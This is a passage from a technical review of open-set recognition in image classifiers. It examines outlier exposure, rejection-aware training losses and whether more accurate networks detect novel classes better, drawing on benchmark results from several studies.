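That replacement made detection worse. With MSP as the score, the plain network averaged an AUROC of 88.9% on the four open-set problems. Outlier exposure raised this to 93.2% with the 300,000 images but lowered it to 87.5% with YFCC-15M. Choosing between the two collections therefore involves a trade-off between accuracy and detection on the full CIFAR-10, but not on the small CIFAR-10 problems, where the 300,000 images gave the better result on both.

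### Why outlier exposure failed on larger problems

Wang and colleagues then tried outlier exposure with a bigger network, larger images and more difficult sets of classes, using MLS as the score. The table gives the AUROC for novel classes far from the known ones ("easy") and for those close to them ("hard").

| Training | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Birds, easy | Birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
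| Plain classifier | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Outlier exposure with photographs of places | 82.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC-15M | 79.4% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% |

Outlier exposure with photographs of places slightly improved detection on ImageNet. In every other case, outlier exposure made detection worse, by 9 to 13 points for the easy bird species. The comparison includes no closed-set accuracy for these networks, so it doesn't show how outlier exposure affected classification at this scale.

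Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of overlap between the outliers and the novel test images. They searched the known training images and the outliers for the nearest neighbours of novel test images. On the small problems, the nearest neighbours were outliers, so the network had in effect trained on images like those in the test. On the large problems, the nearest neighbours were often not outliers.

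They also measured the distance directly. For each novel picture, they averaged the distance between its features and those of its closest outliers, then averaged these values over the whole test set. Detection worsened as this distance grew, and a second way of comparing the two sets of features gave the same result.

A correlation like this could have other causes, but the house-number experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues supports the same conclusion. After outlier exposure with house numbers, a CIFAR-10 classifier had learned to reject house numbers and little else. It accepted only 0.03% of new house numbers but still accepted 60.6% of CIFAR-100 pictures, compared with 62.9% for the plain network. A classifier trained with Tiny Images as outliers accepted 26.1% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

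Training on outliers is difficult in practice because nobody knows in advance what the novel inputs will look like. It is fairly easy to find a set of outliers that covers the inputs a ten-class network might receive. But if a network must tell 100 bird species from 100 others, a useful set would probably need many unfamiliar birds, and collecting those is close to solving the original problem by hand.

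### Training that protects accuracy

Some methods make classification an explicit part of the training for rejection. One is intra-class splitting, which Schlachter, Liao and Yang proposed in 2019 and which needs no outliers from outside the known classes. An ordinary classifier first finds the known pictures that it handles badly, and a new network then learns to treat these untypical pictures as "unknown". This alone would lower accuracy, because an untypical photograph of a cardinal still belongs to the cardinal class. The network therefore has a second output layer, the closed-set regularization layer, which learns the original label of every picture. Both layers use the same features, so those features must keep the information that separates the known classes.

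Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, avoid outliers in another way. Their network answers one yes-or-no question per class: does the picture belong to this class or not? For a picture of class y with logits g_1 to g_K, the loss is

L_OVA = −log σ(g_y) − sum over all other classes i of log(1 − σ(g_i))

where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) turns one logit into a probability without regard to the others. OVA stands for one-versus-all. A novel picture can receive "no" from every class, which softmax doesn't allow.

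To get one set of probabilities from the separate answers, Cheng and colleagues derive

p_k = exp(g_k) / (1 + exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K))

and give what is left, 1/(1 + exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K)), to "none of the known classes". The only change from softmax is the 1 in the denominator, which acts as a background class with a fixed logit of 0. It makes the size of the logits count. Softmax can't tell (2, 0, 0) from (−3, −5, −5), but the new formula gives the top class 71% in the first case, with 10% for "none", and 5% in the second, with 94% for "none".

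Yes-or-no training can weaken classification, particularly with many classes, because each question has far more negative examples than positive ones and none of them asks the network to choose between two similar classes. Cheng and colleagues therefore add an ordinary classification loss:

L = β · L_OVA + (1 − β) · (−log p_y)

with β = 0.95 on the CIFAR datasets. (They also include a term that pulls each class into a tighter cluster.) On CIFAR-100 the hybrid network reached 78.60%, yes-or-no training alone 78.00% and a plain network 75.83%.

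Only part of the gain over the plain network comes from the loss. The plain network was trained with batches of 128 pictures and the others with batches of 64, and Cheng and colleagues found that the larger batch lowered accuracy by about one point in their own design. A fairer baseline is their design with ordinary cross-entropy, which scored 77.02%. The hybrid loss's smaller advantage over this baseline disappeared in a larger network, where it scored 79.84%, below both yes-or-no training alone (80.29%) and cross-entropy in the same design (80.66%). On 200 ImageNet classes, yes-or-no training alone lowered accuracy, and the hybrid loss restored it to about the level of cross-entropy.

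A more direct approach is to set a limit on how much classification may suffer. Katz-Samuels and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method called WOODS, which learns from unlabelled "wild" pictures, a mixture of known and novel ones that a system collects in use. As Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, describes it, training minimizes the share of wild pictures that the detector accepts, under two conditions:

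- the average loss from rejecting known pictures is at most α
- the average classification loss on known pictures is at most τ

Without the first condition, the network could reject everything. The second is meant to protect accuracy, but it only limits the loss on training pictures, so a network can meet it and still classify new pictures less accurately.

### A test on diseased apple leaves

Shah compared WOODS with simpler methods on a practical problem, recognizing four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Three methods used the same 1,600 outliers, and WOODS received them mixed with unlabelled leaf pictures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each of the five classes, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. The last column shows how well each network distinguished leaves from cars in photographs.

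| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 93.4% | 48.2% |
| Yes-or-no output for each class | 94.2% | 75.1% |
| Background class | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| WOODS | 91.6% | 77.7% |

Shah concludes that accuracy stays stable across the methods. The figures broadly support this, but they are not from repeated runs, so the gains of less than a point may be due to chance. Energy fine-tuning lost some accuracy, as it did in the OpenImages comparison, and WOODS lost the most despite its accuracy condition.

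The background class did best on both measures. Shah treats it as an upper bound because engineers rarely have labelled outliers when they first train a network. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same outliers, so the comparison with them is fairer than that reasoning suggests. One real difference is that the background-class network learned both tasks together, starting from the ImageNet weights, while the other two methods modified an already trained leaf classifier.

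The final accuracies also leave out earlier failures during training. With a high learning rate (the size of each training step) and a large λ, outlier exposure made the network give nearly uniform probabilities even to leaves. In early attempts with WOODS, the weight on the wild pictures grew without bound and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to slow the weight's growth, cap it, and loosen the limit α from 0.05 to 0.1. The two tasks can thus conflict seriously during training even when a well-tuned network loses almost no accuracy in the end, and tuning requires setting aside known pictures to check accuracy.

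### Richer features instead of outliers

GradMix, introduced in *Informed Mixing* (Xu, Kao and Keuper, 2025), is designed to improve both classification and novelty detection by making the network learn more about the known classes. Xu, Kao and Keuper observe that a classifier tends to rely on a few telling details and ignore the rest. During training, GradMix finds the part of a picture that activates the network most and covers it with a small copy of another picture, so the network has to learn from what remains visible. If it already recognizes a bird by its bill, for example, it must also learn the wings or the tail, which may later help it detect an unfamiliar species.

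GradMix is one part of a system that also learns by comparing images with each other and with altered copies of themselves. The complete system had an accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10, 78.0% on CIFAR-100 and 72.5% on half of TinyImageNet, compared with 94.0%, 71.6% and 63.7% for an ordinary classifier. However, Xu and colleagues took the ordinary classifier's figures from earlier papers. On CIFAR-100, Cheng and colleagues' plain network scored 75.8% and Wang and colleagues' scored 78.7%, so the large gain on that dataset may come more from a weak baseline than from GradMix. Within Xu and colleagues' own system, adding GradMix raised the open-set AUROC by more than three points on both CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

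### Altered pictures of known classes

All the accuracies so far were measured on test pictures that look like the training pictures. *The Best of Both Worlds*, the 2024 paper whose proof of a conflict appeared in the previous section, reports that several leading detection methods lose much of their accuracy when pictures of known classes contain even slight noise. This fits the argument behind that proof, since training a network to be less confident about outliers can also make it less confident about noisy pictures that resemble them.

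Wang and colleagues offer indirect support. Their measure, outlier-aware accuracy, counts a result as correct if the network accepts a picture and classifies it correctly, or rejects a picture it would have mislabelled. Averaged over all thresholds, with MLS as the score, outlier-aware accuracy was 0.658 for a plain classifier and 0.611 after outlier exposure with YFCC-15M. Because the measure combines classification and rejection, the drop could come from either or both.

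*The Best of Both Worlds* addresses the problem by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Its network estimates the probability of each class and, separately, how strongly the evidence supports those probabilities. Training on outliers lowers the estimated strength of the evidence without flattening the class probabilities. A noisy photograph of a cardinal may then be scored as somewhat unfamiliar, while "cardinal" remains much more probable than the other species.

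GradMix works through the network's features. Xu and colleagues tested their networks on pictures of known classes with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by an average of 18.1 points without GradMix and 16.0 points with it. On TinyImageNet, GradMix reduced the drop by only about one point, and at the mildest strength accuracy fell more with GradMix (25.3 points) than without it (22.6 points).

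## Do more accurate classifiers detect novel classes better?

More accurate classifiers usually detect novel classes better, although the link weakens among the most accurate networks. Part of the link comes from how AUROC counts known pictures that the network misclassifies. The main evidence is the study by Vaze and colleagues that the bird example came from.

A more accurate classifier could plausibly be worse at detecting novel classes. A network can gain accuracy by fitting its features more closely to the known classes, and those features might be of little use for recognizing anything else. Vaze and colleagues tested whether this happens.

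They began with the small datasets common in open-set research and trained a nine-layer network in three ways: as a plain classifier with MSP as the score, with ARPL+CS, and with ARPL alone, which leaves out the generated pictures. For handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, they treated six classes as known and four as novel. Another test used four CIFAR-10 classes as known and CIFAR-100 classes as novel, and the hardest used 20 known and 180 novel classes from TinyImageNet. For each dataset, they trained on five different choices of known classes and averaged the results.

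The Pearson correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means all points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation. The trend was less clear at very high accuracies. AUROC was close to its maximum there, which makes patterns hard to see, but the link itself may also be weaker.

### The problem with pooling datasets

A correlation of 0.95 across several datasets doesn't show that the more accurate of two classifiers for the same problem will also detect novel classes better. These invented figures illustrate why.

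| Dataset | Classifier 1: accuracy | Classifier 1: AUROC | Classifier 2: accuracy | Classifier 2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Medium | 89% | 87% | 87% | 89% |
| Hard | 79% | 77% | 77% | 79% |

On every dataset, the more accurate classifier is worse at detecting novel classes. Yet the correlation between accuracy and detection performance over all six points is 0.97, because both vary far more between datasets than between classifiers. Known digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from novel ones, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. A pooled correlation can therefore help predict how a system will do on a new problem, but engineers choosing between two bird classifiers need to compare them on the same bird dataset.

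Vaze and colleagues compared accuracy on known classes with detection of novel ones in networks trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They tested each network on 1,000 novel classes close in meaning to the known ones ("hard") and 1,000 more distant ones ("easy"). Across several families of network design, the correlation between accuracy and detection performance was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00. For four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as the novel classes, the correlation was 0.97, though four networks are very few for a correlation.

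One network, a vision transformer (ViT), did not follow the ImageNet trend. Its pre-training had included some of the supposedly novel classes, so this was not a fair test of how well it detects novel classes.

### Raising accuracy on purpose

If accuracy helps detection, then ordinary improvements to a classifier should also make it a better detector. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet. They trained for longer, changed how the learning rate falls during training, and used stronger augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class below 100% and spreads the remainder over the other classes. They chose the settings for augmentation and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out pictures of known classes, without using any novel pictures.

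| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published baseline, 30 epochs, MSP | not given | 57.7% | not given |
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| Same training, MLS | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 epochs, new learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
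| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

AUROC rose from 57.7% to 83.0% with a single network, but 11.2 of those 25.3 points only made up for the weak baseline in earlier papers, which had compared their methods with a classifier trained for just 30 epochs.

In this series, which used the same dataset throughout, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.93. Moving to 200 epochs and the new schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 of AUROC, so it probably helped detection in some way other than through accuracy. On the other small datasets, the best setting was no label smoothing.

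Changing the score from maximum softmax probability (MSP) to maximum logit score (MLS) made little difference on TinyImageNet, where the fully trained network reached an AUROC of 82.7% with MSP. On six classes of CIFAR-10, the change raised AUROC from 90.1% to 93.6%.

The same training improvements also eliminated the lead of ARPL+CS, a specialized method. Its published AUROC, averaged over the six small benchmarks, was 14 points above that of the old baseline. After Vaze and colleagues gave both methods the improved training, the plain classifier with MLS scored 0.03 points higher than ARPL+CS. ARPL+CS also took three times as long to train on TinyImageNet. OSRCI, an older method that trains a background class on generated images, averaged 86.6% with improved training, against 94.6% for the plain classifier.

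Some specialized methods kept a small advantage on particular datasets. On handwritten digits, ARPL+CS had a published AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 99.3% for the plain classifier. On CIFAR-10, the published figure was 95.0% for OpenHybrid, which trains a classifier together with a model of how common each set of features is, compared with 93.6% for the plain classifier. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce OpenHybrid's results with their own training, which used far fewer epochs and smaller batches. Despite these exceptions, their comparison is a good reason to distrust a reported gain in detection when the paper doesn't also report closed-set accuracy, since better training alone might explain the gain.

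### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The small benchmarks leave it unclear what counts as a new class. Suppose a network has learned from pictures of Labradors and British Shorthair cats, and then receives a picture of a poodle. If the classes are breeds, the poodle is novel, but if they are dogs and cats, it is known. When the training data covers a hundred bird species, it is fairly obvious that the classes are species.

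Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark from birds, cars, aircraft and ImageNet, and sorted the novel classes by their similarity to the known ones. For the birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Each species has a list of how often each attribute appears in its pictures, and the similarity of two species is the cosine of the angle between their lists. A novel species is hard if it closely resembles at least one known species. For the cars, a hard novel class can have the same make, model and body type as a known class but come from a different year. For the aircraft, it can be another variant from a known family, such as the Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known.

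A classifier with high closed-set accuracy can still do worse when the novel classes are hard. On the cars, the plain classifier had a closed-set accuracy of 97.1%. With the same known pictures in both tests, the area under its OSCR curve was 92.2% with easy novel cars and 81.1% with hard ones.

With similar closed-set accuracy, the plain classifier and ARPL again performed broadly alike. The plain classifier's AUROC was 3.7 to 4.8 points higher on birds and aircraft, while ARPL's was higher on ImageNet, by 0.6 points on easy classes and 1.2 on hard ones. ARPL+CS was left out because it needed too much memory.

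The ImageNet split ranks novel classes by their distance in the ImageNet class hierarchy, summed over all 1,000 known classes. This sum can be large even for a novel class that is nearly identical to one known class, so the split may mislabel that novel class as easy.

### Hundreds of ImageNet models

A larger study supports the link and also shows where it weakens. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 trained ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked the novel classes by its average confidence on each class, then picked eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from level 0, the easiest for that classifier to reject, to level 10, the hardest.

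Of the factors they examined, accuracy was the best predictor of detection. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of values, was 0.65 overall and between 0.6 and 0.73 at levels 0 to 8. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, and at the two hardest levels accuracy was a much weaker predictor. No network reliably detected certain novel classes. For example, all 525 labelled more than half of the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known species that looks almost the same.

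Because all the models had the same known classes, differences between datasets can't explain these correlations. But each model had its own set of novel classes at each level, so two models with the same AUROC at level 5 may have been tested on different classes. Galil and colleagues drew the novel classes from ImageNet-21k, and some of the models had been pre-trained on it before learning the 1,000 known classes. Like the ViT in the smaller study, those models may have done well partly because they had already seen the "novel" classes.

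Most of the 525 models detected novel classes worse with MLS than with MSP. Vision transformers were the main exception, and the best model in the study improved by 10.6% with MLS.

### Why might accuracy help?

Vaze and colleagues offer one explanation based on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. With unlimited data, a network that minimizes cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. They argue that a network with fewer test errors is probably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign of a problem, such as a new class.

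This explanation is incomplete. A network that gives each of 100 equally common species a probability of 1% is perfectly calibrated, yet it classifies only 1 in 100 pictures correctly and can't detect novel species. Calibration is also defined only for pictures of known species, so it doesn't require low confidence on novel ones.

But the quality of a network's confidence seems to matter. Galil and colleagues measured how often a model is more confident in a correct prediction than in a wrong one on pictures of known classes. Over all models, this measure predicted novelty detection less well than accuracy did, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.5. It predicted detection better among the most accurate fifth of models, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77.

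A second explanation concerns the length of the feature vector, which tends to be smaller for novel inputs. Suppose a network without bias terms gives a picture the logits (2, 1, 0). Doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the logits to (4, 2, 0). This lowers the cross-entropy loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the second is. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of pictures that the network classifies correctly and shortens those of doubtful ones.

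Vaze and colleagues tracked feature lengths while training on six classes of CIFAR-10. Known and novel pictures started with features of similar length, but the features of known pictures then grew much more. Length alone worked well as a novelty score. They reason that a stronger classifier gives clear known pictures longer features, while it treats novel pictures like doubtful training examples. The claim about novel pictures is an assumption, and it can fail when a novel bird looks like a clear example of a known class.

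### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) examines what the shorter features consist of. It proposes that a detector based on logits works mainly because familiar features are missing from a novel picture, so the detector does not need to find anything new there. A class's logit is a weighted sum of features, so an unfamiliar bird that lacks the known bills and wing patterns will score low for every species.

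Counts of active features fit this account. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features exceeded 1 on average for pictures from known classes, compared with six for pictures from novel classes.

To check that the missing features belonged to the object and not to the background, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the object in pictures of known classes and recorded which features changed. Across 857 pictures of novel classes, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the picture with the lowest maximum logit, these features accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5.

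They also tested three predictions:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from a picture's features to the nearest class centre and gives no special weight to the features that matter for that class. On six known CIFAR-10 classes, AUROC was 88.3% for the maximum logit and 59.7% for the Mahalanobis score. On the hard ImageNet classes, the figures were 73.2% and 51.5%.
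- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects lowered AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- Training on additional labelled classes should produce more informative features. With ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The blurring and the additional classes provide good support, but the Mahalanobis result does not hold everywhere. Vaze and colleagues compared published scores for CIFAR-100 classifiers on six other image collections, where the Mahalanobis score averaged 84.1% and their own maximum-logit result averaged 80.8%. Those collections differ from CIFAR-100 in appearance as well as in class, which may favour a distance measure.

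The test with additional classes is the most relevant to the link between accuracy and detection. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the additional classes would improve both classification and detection, but they report only the detection scores. Their hypothesis therefore explains how richer features can help detection, but they don't show that these features also raise accuracy.

It also explains some failures. A picture of a known bird next to an unknown one contains many familiar features, so the system will accept it. A novel bird can also share most of its features with a known species. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for this case, where the network confidently labels the new class as the known one it resembles. Learning features that better separate the known species from each other may do nothing to prevent this error.

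### Mistakes on known pictures

Some of the correlation follows from arithmetic. AUROC compares novel pictures with all known ones, including those that the network misclassifies. If a is the closed-set accuracy, then

AUROC = a · AUROC_right + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

where AUROC_right uses only the known pictures with correct labels and AUROC_wrong only those with incorrect labels. Suppose a detector separates correctly classified pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of 95%, but can't tell misclassified pictures from novel ones at all, so that AUROC_wrong is 50%. At 60% accuracy, the total is 77%. At 90% accuracy it is 90.5%, even though neither of the two separate scores has improved.

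Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, found that most detectors confuse mistakes on known pictures with novel inputs. They trained 396 classifiers, many on data in which 9% to 40% of the labels were wrong, and applied 20 post-hoc detectors to each. Some of the wrong labels came from human annotators and others were simulated. For every detector, they measured AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified known pictures.

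This offers a simple reason why MSP follows accuracy so closely. MSP falls when the network splits its probability between known classes, as with the two similar sparrows, just as it does when a picture shows a new class. A more accurate network splits its probability less on known pictures, which raises AUROC even if its outputs on novel pictures stay the same. The improvement is of limited use to someone who wants correct names, because the weaker network would have misnamed most of the known pictures that are saved from rejection.

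In tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, wrong training labels usually hurt detection as well as classification. A detector based on the nearest training pictures had an AUROC of 93.6% with clean CIFAR-10 labels and 86.3% with the worst human labels. But the effect depended on the detector and the data. On photographs of clothing, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 87.1% to 91.0% when 38% of the training labels were wrong. The novel pictures included digits, textures and satellite images, so the tests are little guide to detecting novel classes that look like the known ones.

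### Videos and brain recordings

The pooling problem also arises in work on video. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) tested two models, STRM and SAFSAR, on five datasets. The models had to recognize an action, such as a type of dive, from one or five example videos per class. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.84 for STRM. For SAFSAR, it was 0.99 with one example per class and 0.97 with five.

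Each of these correlations uses five points, one per dataset, and the datasets differ greatly in difficulty. With one example per class, SAFSAR's accuracy ranged from 62.1% to 95.0%. Comparing the two models on the same dataset gives a less consistent result. The table shows this comparison for three of the datasets, with five examples per class.

| Dataset | STRM accuracy | STRM AUROC | SAFSAR accuracy | SAFSAR AUROC |
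|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 74.7% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 71.5% |
| NTURGBD | 95.1% | 74.7% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| UCF101 | 95.5% | 86.8% | 98.3% | 98.0% |

On NTURGBD, STRM was 3.6 points more accurate than SAFSAR but almost 17 points worse at detection. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Berti and colleagues used MSP with STRM and the maximum logit with SAFSAR, and the two models have very different designs. Still, accuracy alone would not have shown which model was the better detector. Adding a small network trained to reject unfamiliar actions also improved AUROC for both models on all five datasets, so detection depended on more than having a good classifier.

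Detection can also be poor when the classifier is mediocre. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify types of epileptic seizure from electrical recordings of the brain. In each round, they left one of four common types out of training and used it, along with four rare types, as novel classes. Closed-set accuracy averaged between 55% and 74%, depending on the round. The best of seven detectors reached an average AUROC of 66% on the rare types, and none exceeded 59% on the common type left out of training.

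Bakhtiarvand and colleagues suggest that the classifier's moderate accuracy limits what any post-hoc detector can achieve. In their least accurate round, detection of the rare types was close to guessing, which fits this view. But the known classes changed from round to round, and some test sets contained recordings from only three to five patients. The study also cannot separate the effect of new seizure types from that of new patients, because the networks had never trained on labelled seizures from the patients with the rare types. A detector may have responded partly to an unfamiliar person's brain activity.

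## When does higher accuracy stop helping detection?

Higher accuracy stops reliably improving detection once a classifier is about as accurate as ordinary training makes it. Beyond that point, detection depends on how engineers gained the extra accuracy and which novelty score they use. The original correlation between accuracy and detection came mostly from networks that differed in design or size, or were trained on different classes, so accuracy was rarely the only thing that changed.

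Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed two of these differences. Their networks all used the ResNet-50 design, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known classes, and differed only in training recipe.

### Fifty-six recipes for one network

The researchers collected 56 trained networks, none of them optimized for detection. One followed the original ResNet-50 training recipe. Fifteen came from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to fool it. Most of the others used data augmentation, were first trained by comparing images, or followed modern recipes that combine many improvements.

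Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight sets of novel pictures in four groups. The "near" group contained classes similar to those of ImageNet, and the "far" group contained nature photographs, textures and other photographs. The "extreme" group contained handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and the "synthetic" group contained artificial images that test for particular weaknesses, such as a failing sensor. They tuned any settings a detector had separately for each network, using other known and novel pictures.

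Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the original recipe. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that level, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over the whole range.

A correlation of −0.082 is very weak, since accuracy accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank. With 56 data points, it could easily arise by chance. Krumpl and colleagues report it as highly significant, so they apparently calculated it from thousands of individual results, one for each combination of network, detector and test. The large differences between detectors and tests hide much of any trend in such a calculation. If each network counts once, with its average AUROC, the correlation is about −0.54 among the 26 networks above 76.19% accuracy. The more accurate of these networks therefore tended to detect worse on average, but accuracy is almost useless for predicting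 how one detector will do on one test.

Even the averages vary widely among networks of similar accuracy.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 42.1% |
| AutoAugment | 77.52% | 40.2% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 40.8% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 52.9% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.37% | 63.4% |
| "A3", a modern combined recipe | 77.45% | 72.6% |

AutoAugment and AugMix, which alter the training pictures, raised accuracy by more than a percentage point and slightly improved detection. Three other training recipes gained about as much accuracy but made detection much worse. Two more recipes, A1 and A1h, reached accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15%, but their average AUROCs were 84.7% and 75.7%.

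The rising part of the curve consists mainly of adversarially trained networks, so it should also be interpreted cautiously. In one series, stronger adversarial changes lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2% and average AUROC from 88.9% to 74.5%. Adversarial training also reduces the differences between logits, which could harm detection even if accuracy didn't fall.

Calibration predicted detection performance little better than accuracy did, which weakens the explanation Vaze and colleagues gave for the original correlation. Krumpl and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Its correlation with AUROC was −0.17 overall and −0.33 among the adversarially trained networks, with little or no relation in the other groups. For example, two modern recipes with accuracies just below 80% had calibration errors of 3% and 22%,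 yet their average AUROCs were within half a point of each other.

### The detector has to suit the network

The rise and fall in AUROC differed greatly between detectors. As accuracy rose towards 76.19%, AUROC climbed steeply for MSP but only modestly for KNN, which measures the distance from a picture's features to those of its nearest training pictures. Above 76.19%, AUROC fell markedly for ReAct, which caps unusually high feature values before computing a score, and for SCALE, which rescales the features. The drop was negligible for GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at several layers with their usual values, and KLM showed no drop.

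Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. The group of novel pictures explained 34.22%, mainly because the near group is much harder to detect than the rest. The pairing of network and detector explained 21.05%, more than the network alone (9.69%) or the detector alone (7.08%).

Suppose that detector A scores 90% on one network and 80% on another, while detector B scores 80% on the first and 90% on the second. Both detectors average 85%, and so do both networks, so the pairing of detector with network explains all the variation. In the real data, pairing explained about a third of the variation when Krumpl and colleagues left out the near group, on which nearly all detectors struggle. It still explained 16.5% when they left out the far group instead.

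These shares also limit how much accuracy can matter. Accuracy is a property of the network, so any effect it has on all detectors and tests alike must be part of the 9.69%.

Several detectors, including ReAct and SCALE, performed best or nearly best on the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. GRAM ranked second and was more consistent, with an average AUROC 1.7 points below its result on the original recipe. An engineer who switches to a recipe that gives higher accuracy should therefore test the detector again, because a good result on the old network may not carry over.

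### How a better recipe can hide novel pictures

Mixup is a training method that can improve classification but weaken detection. It blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 60% cardinal and 40% sparrow has target probabilities of 60% and 40%. Cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the cardinal's logit exceeds the sparrow's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. For an unblended cardinal, a larger gap always lowers the loss, which encourages the network to produce longer feature vectors for clear pictures of known classes. Mixup weakens this incentive, so it reduces a difference in feature length that helps separate known classes from novel ones.

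The measurements fit this account. Krumpl and colleagues compared four recipes: the original, Mixup, CutMix (which pastes part of one picture onto another and blends the labels), and "TorchVision 2", which combines Mixup and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and averaging of the network's weights over time. From the first recipe to the last, the features became shorter and less spread out. The share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times as high under TorchVision 2 as under the original recipe. The maximum logits also covered a narrower range, so those of known and novel pictures overlapped more.

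The table shows FPR95 with nature photographs as the novel pictures.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.19% | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct did far better than the maximum logit on ordinarily trained networks, but worse on networks trained with these training recipes. In ordinarily trained networks, novel pictures produce lower but more uneven feature values than known ones. ReAct relies on this pattern, and the recipes change it. KNN and GRAM, which depend less on the size of particular values, held up better.

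The comparison can't show which ingredient of TorchVision 2 harmed detection most. Label smoothing, one of those ingredients, improved detection when Vaze and colleagues added it to their training on TinyImageNet.

### Do detectors merely find likely errors?

Like Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, Krumpl and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for known pictures with right labels and for those with wrong labels. They also measured how well each score separates these two groups from each other, without any novel pictures. The table gives averages over all the networks and test groups.

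| Detector | Right labels against novel | Wrong labels against novel | Right against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

MSP partly detects likely classification errors. It separates novel pictures from correctly classified ones but often confuses them with misclassified ones. GRAM separates novel pictures from both equally well, and its score is unrelated to whether the predicted label is right.

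We can calculate the effect of accuracy alone from the first two columns. If accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and nothing else changed, AUROC would rise by 2.3 points for MSP, 0.5 for KNN and almost nothing for GRAM. This effect can't explain the whole pattern, because Krumpl and colleagues also found the rise and fall when they looked only at correctly classified pictures, and when they looked only at misclassified ones.

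The result also qualifies the earlier finding that most detectors confuse misclassified known pictures with novel ones. On the network trained with the original recipe, all 21 detectors separated the two significantly better than guessing.

GRAM's insensitivity to classification errors can be a disadvantage. If a network misclassifies a sparrow from a known class, MSP may reject the picture and so prevent the mistake, whereas GRAM does not flag the error. Someone who mainly wants correct labels may prefer MSP even if its AUROC is lower.

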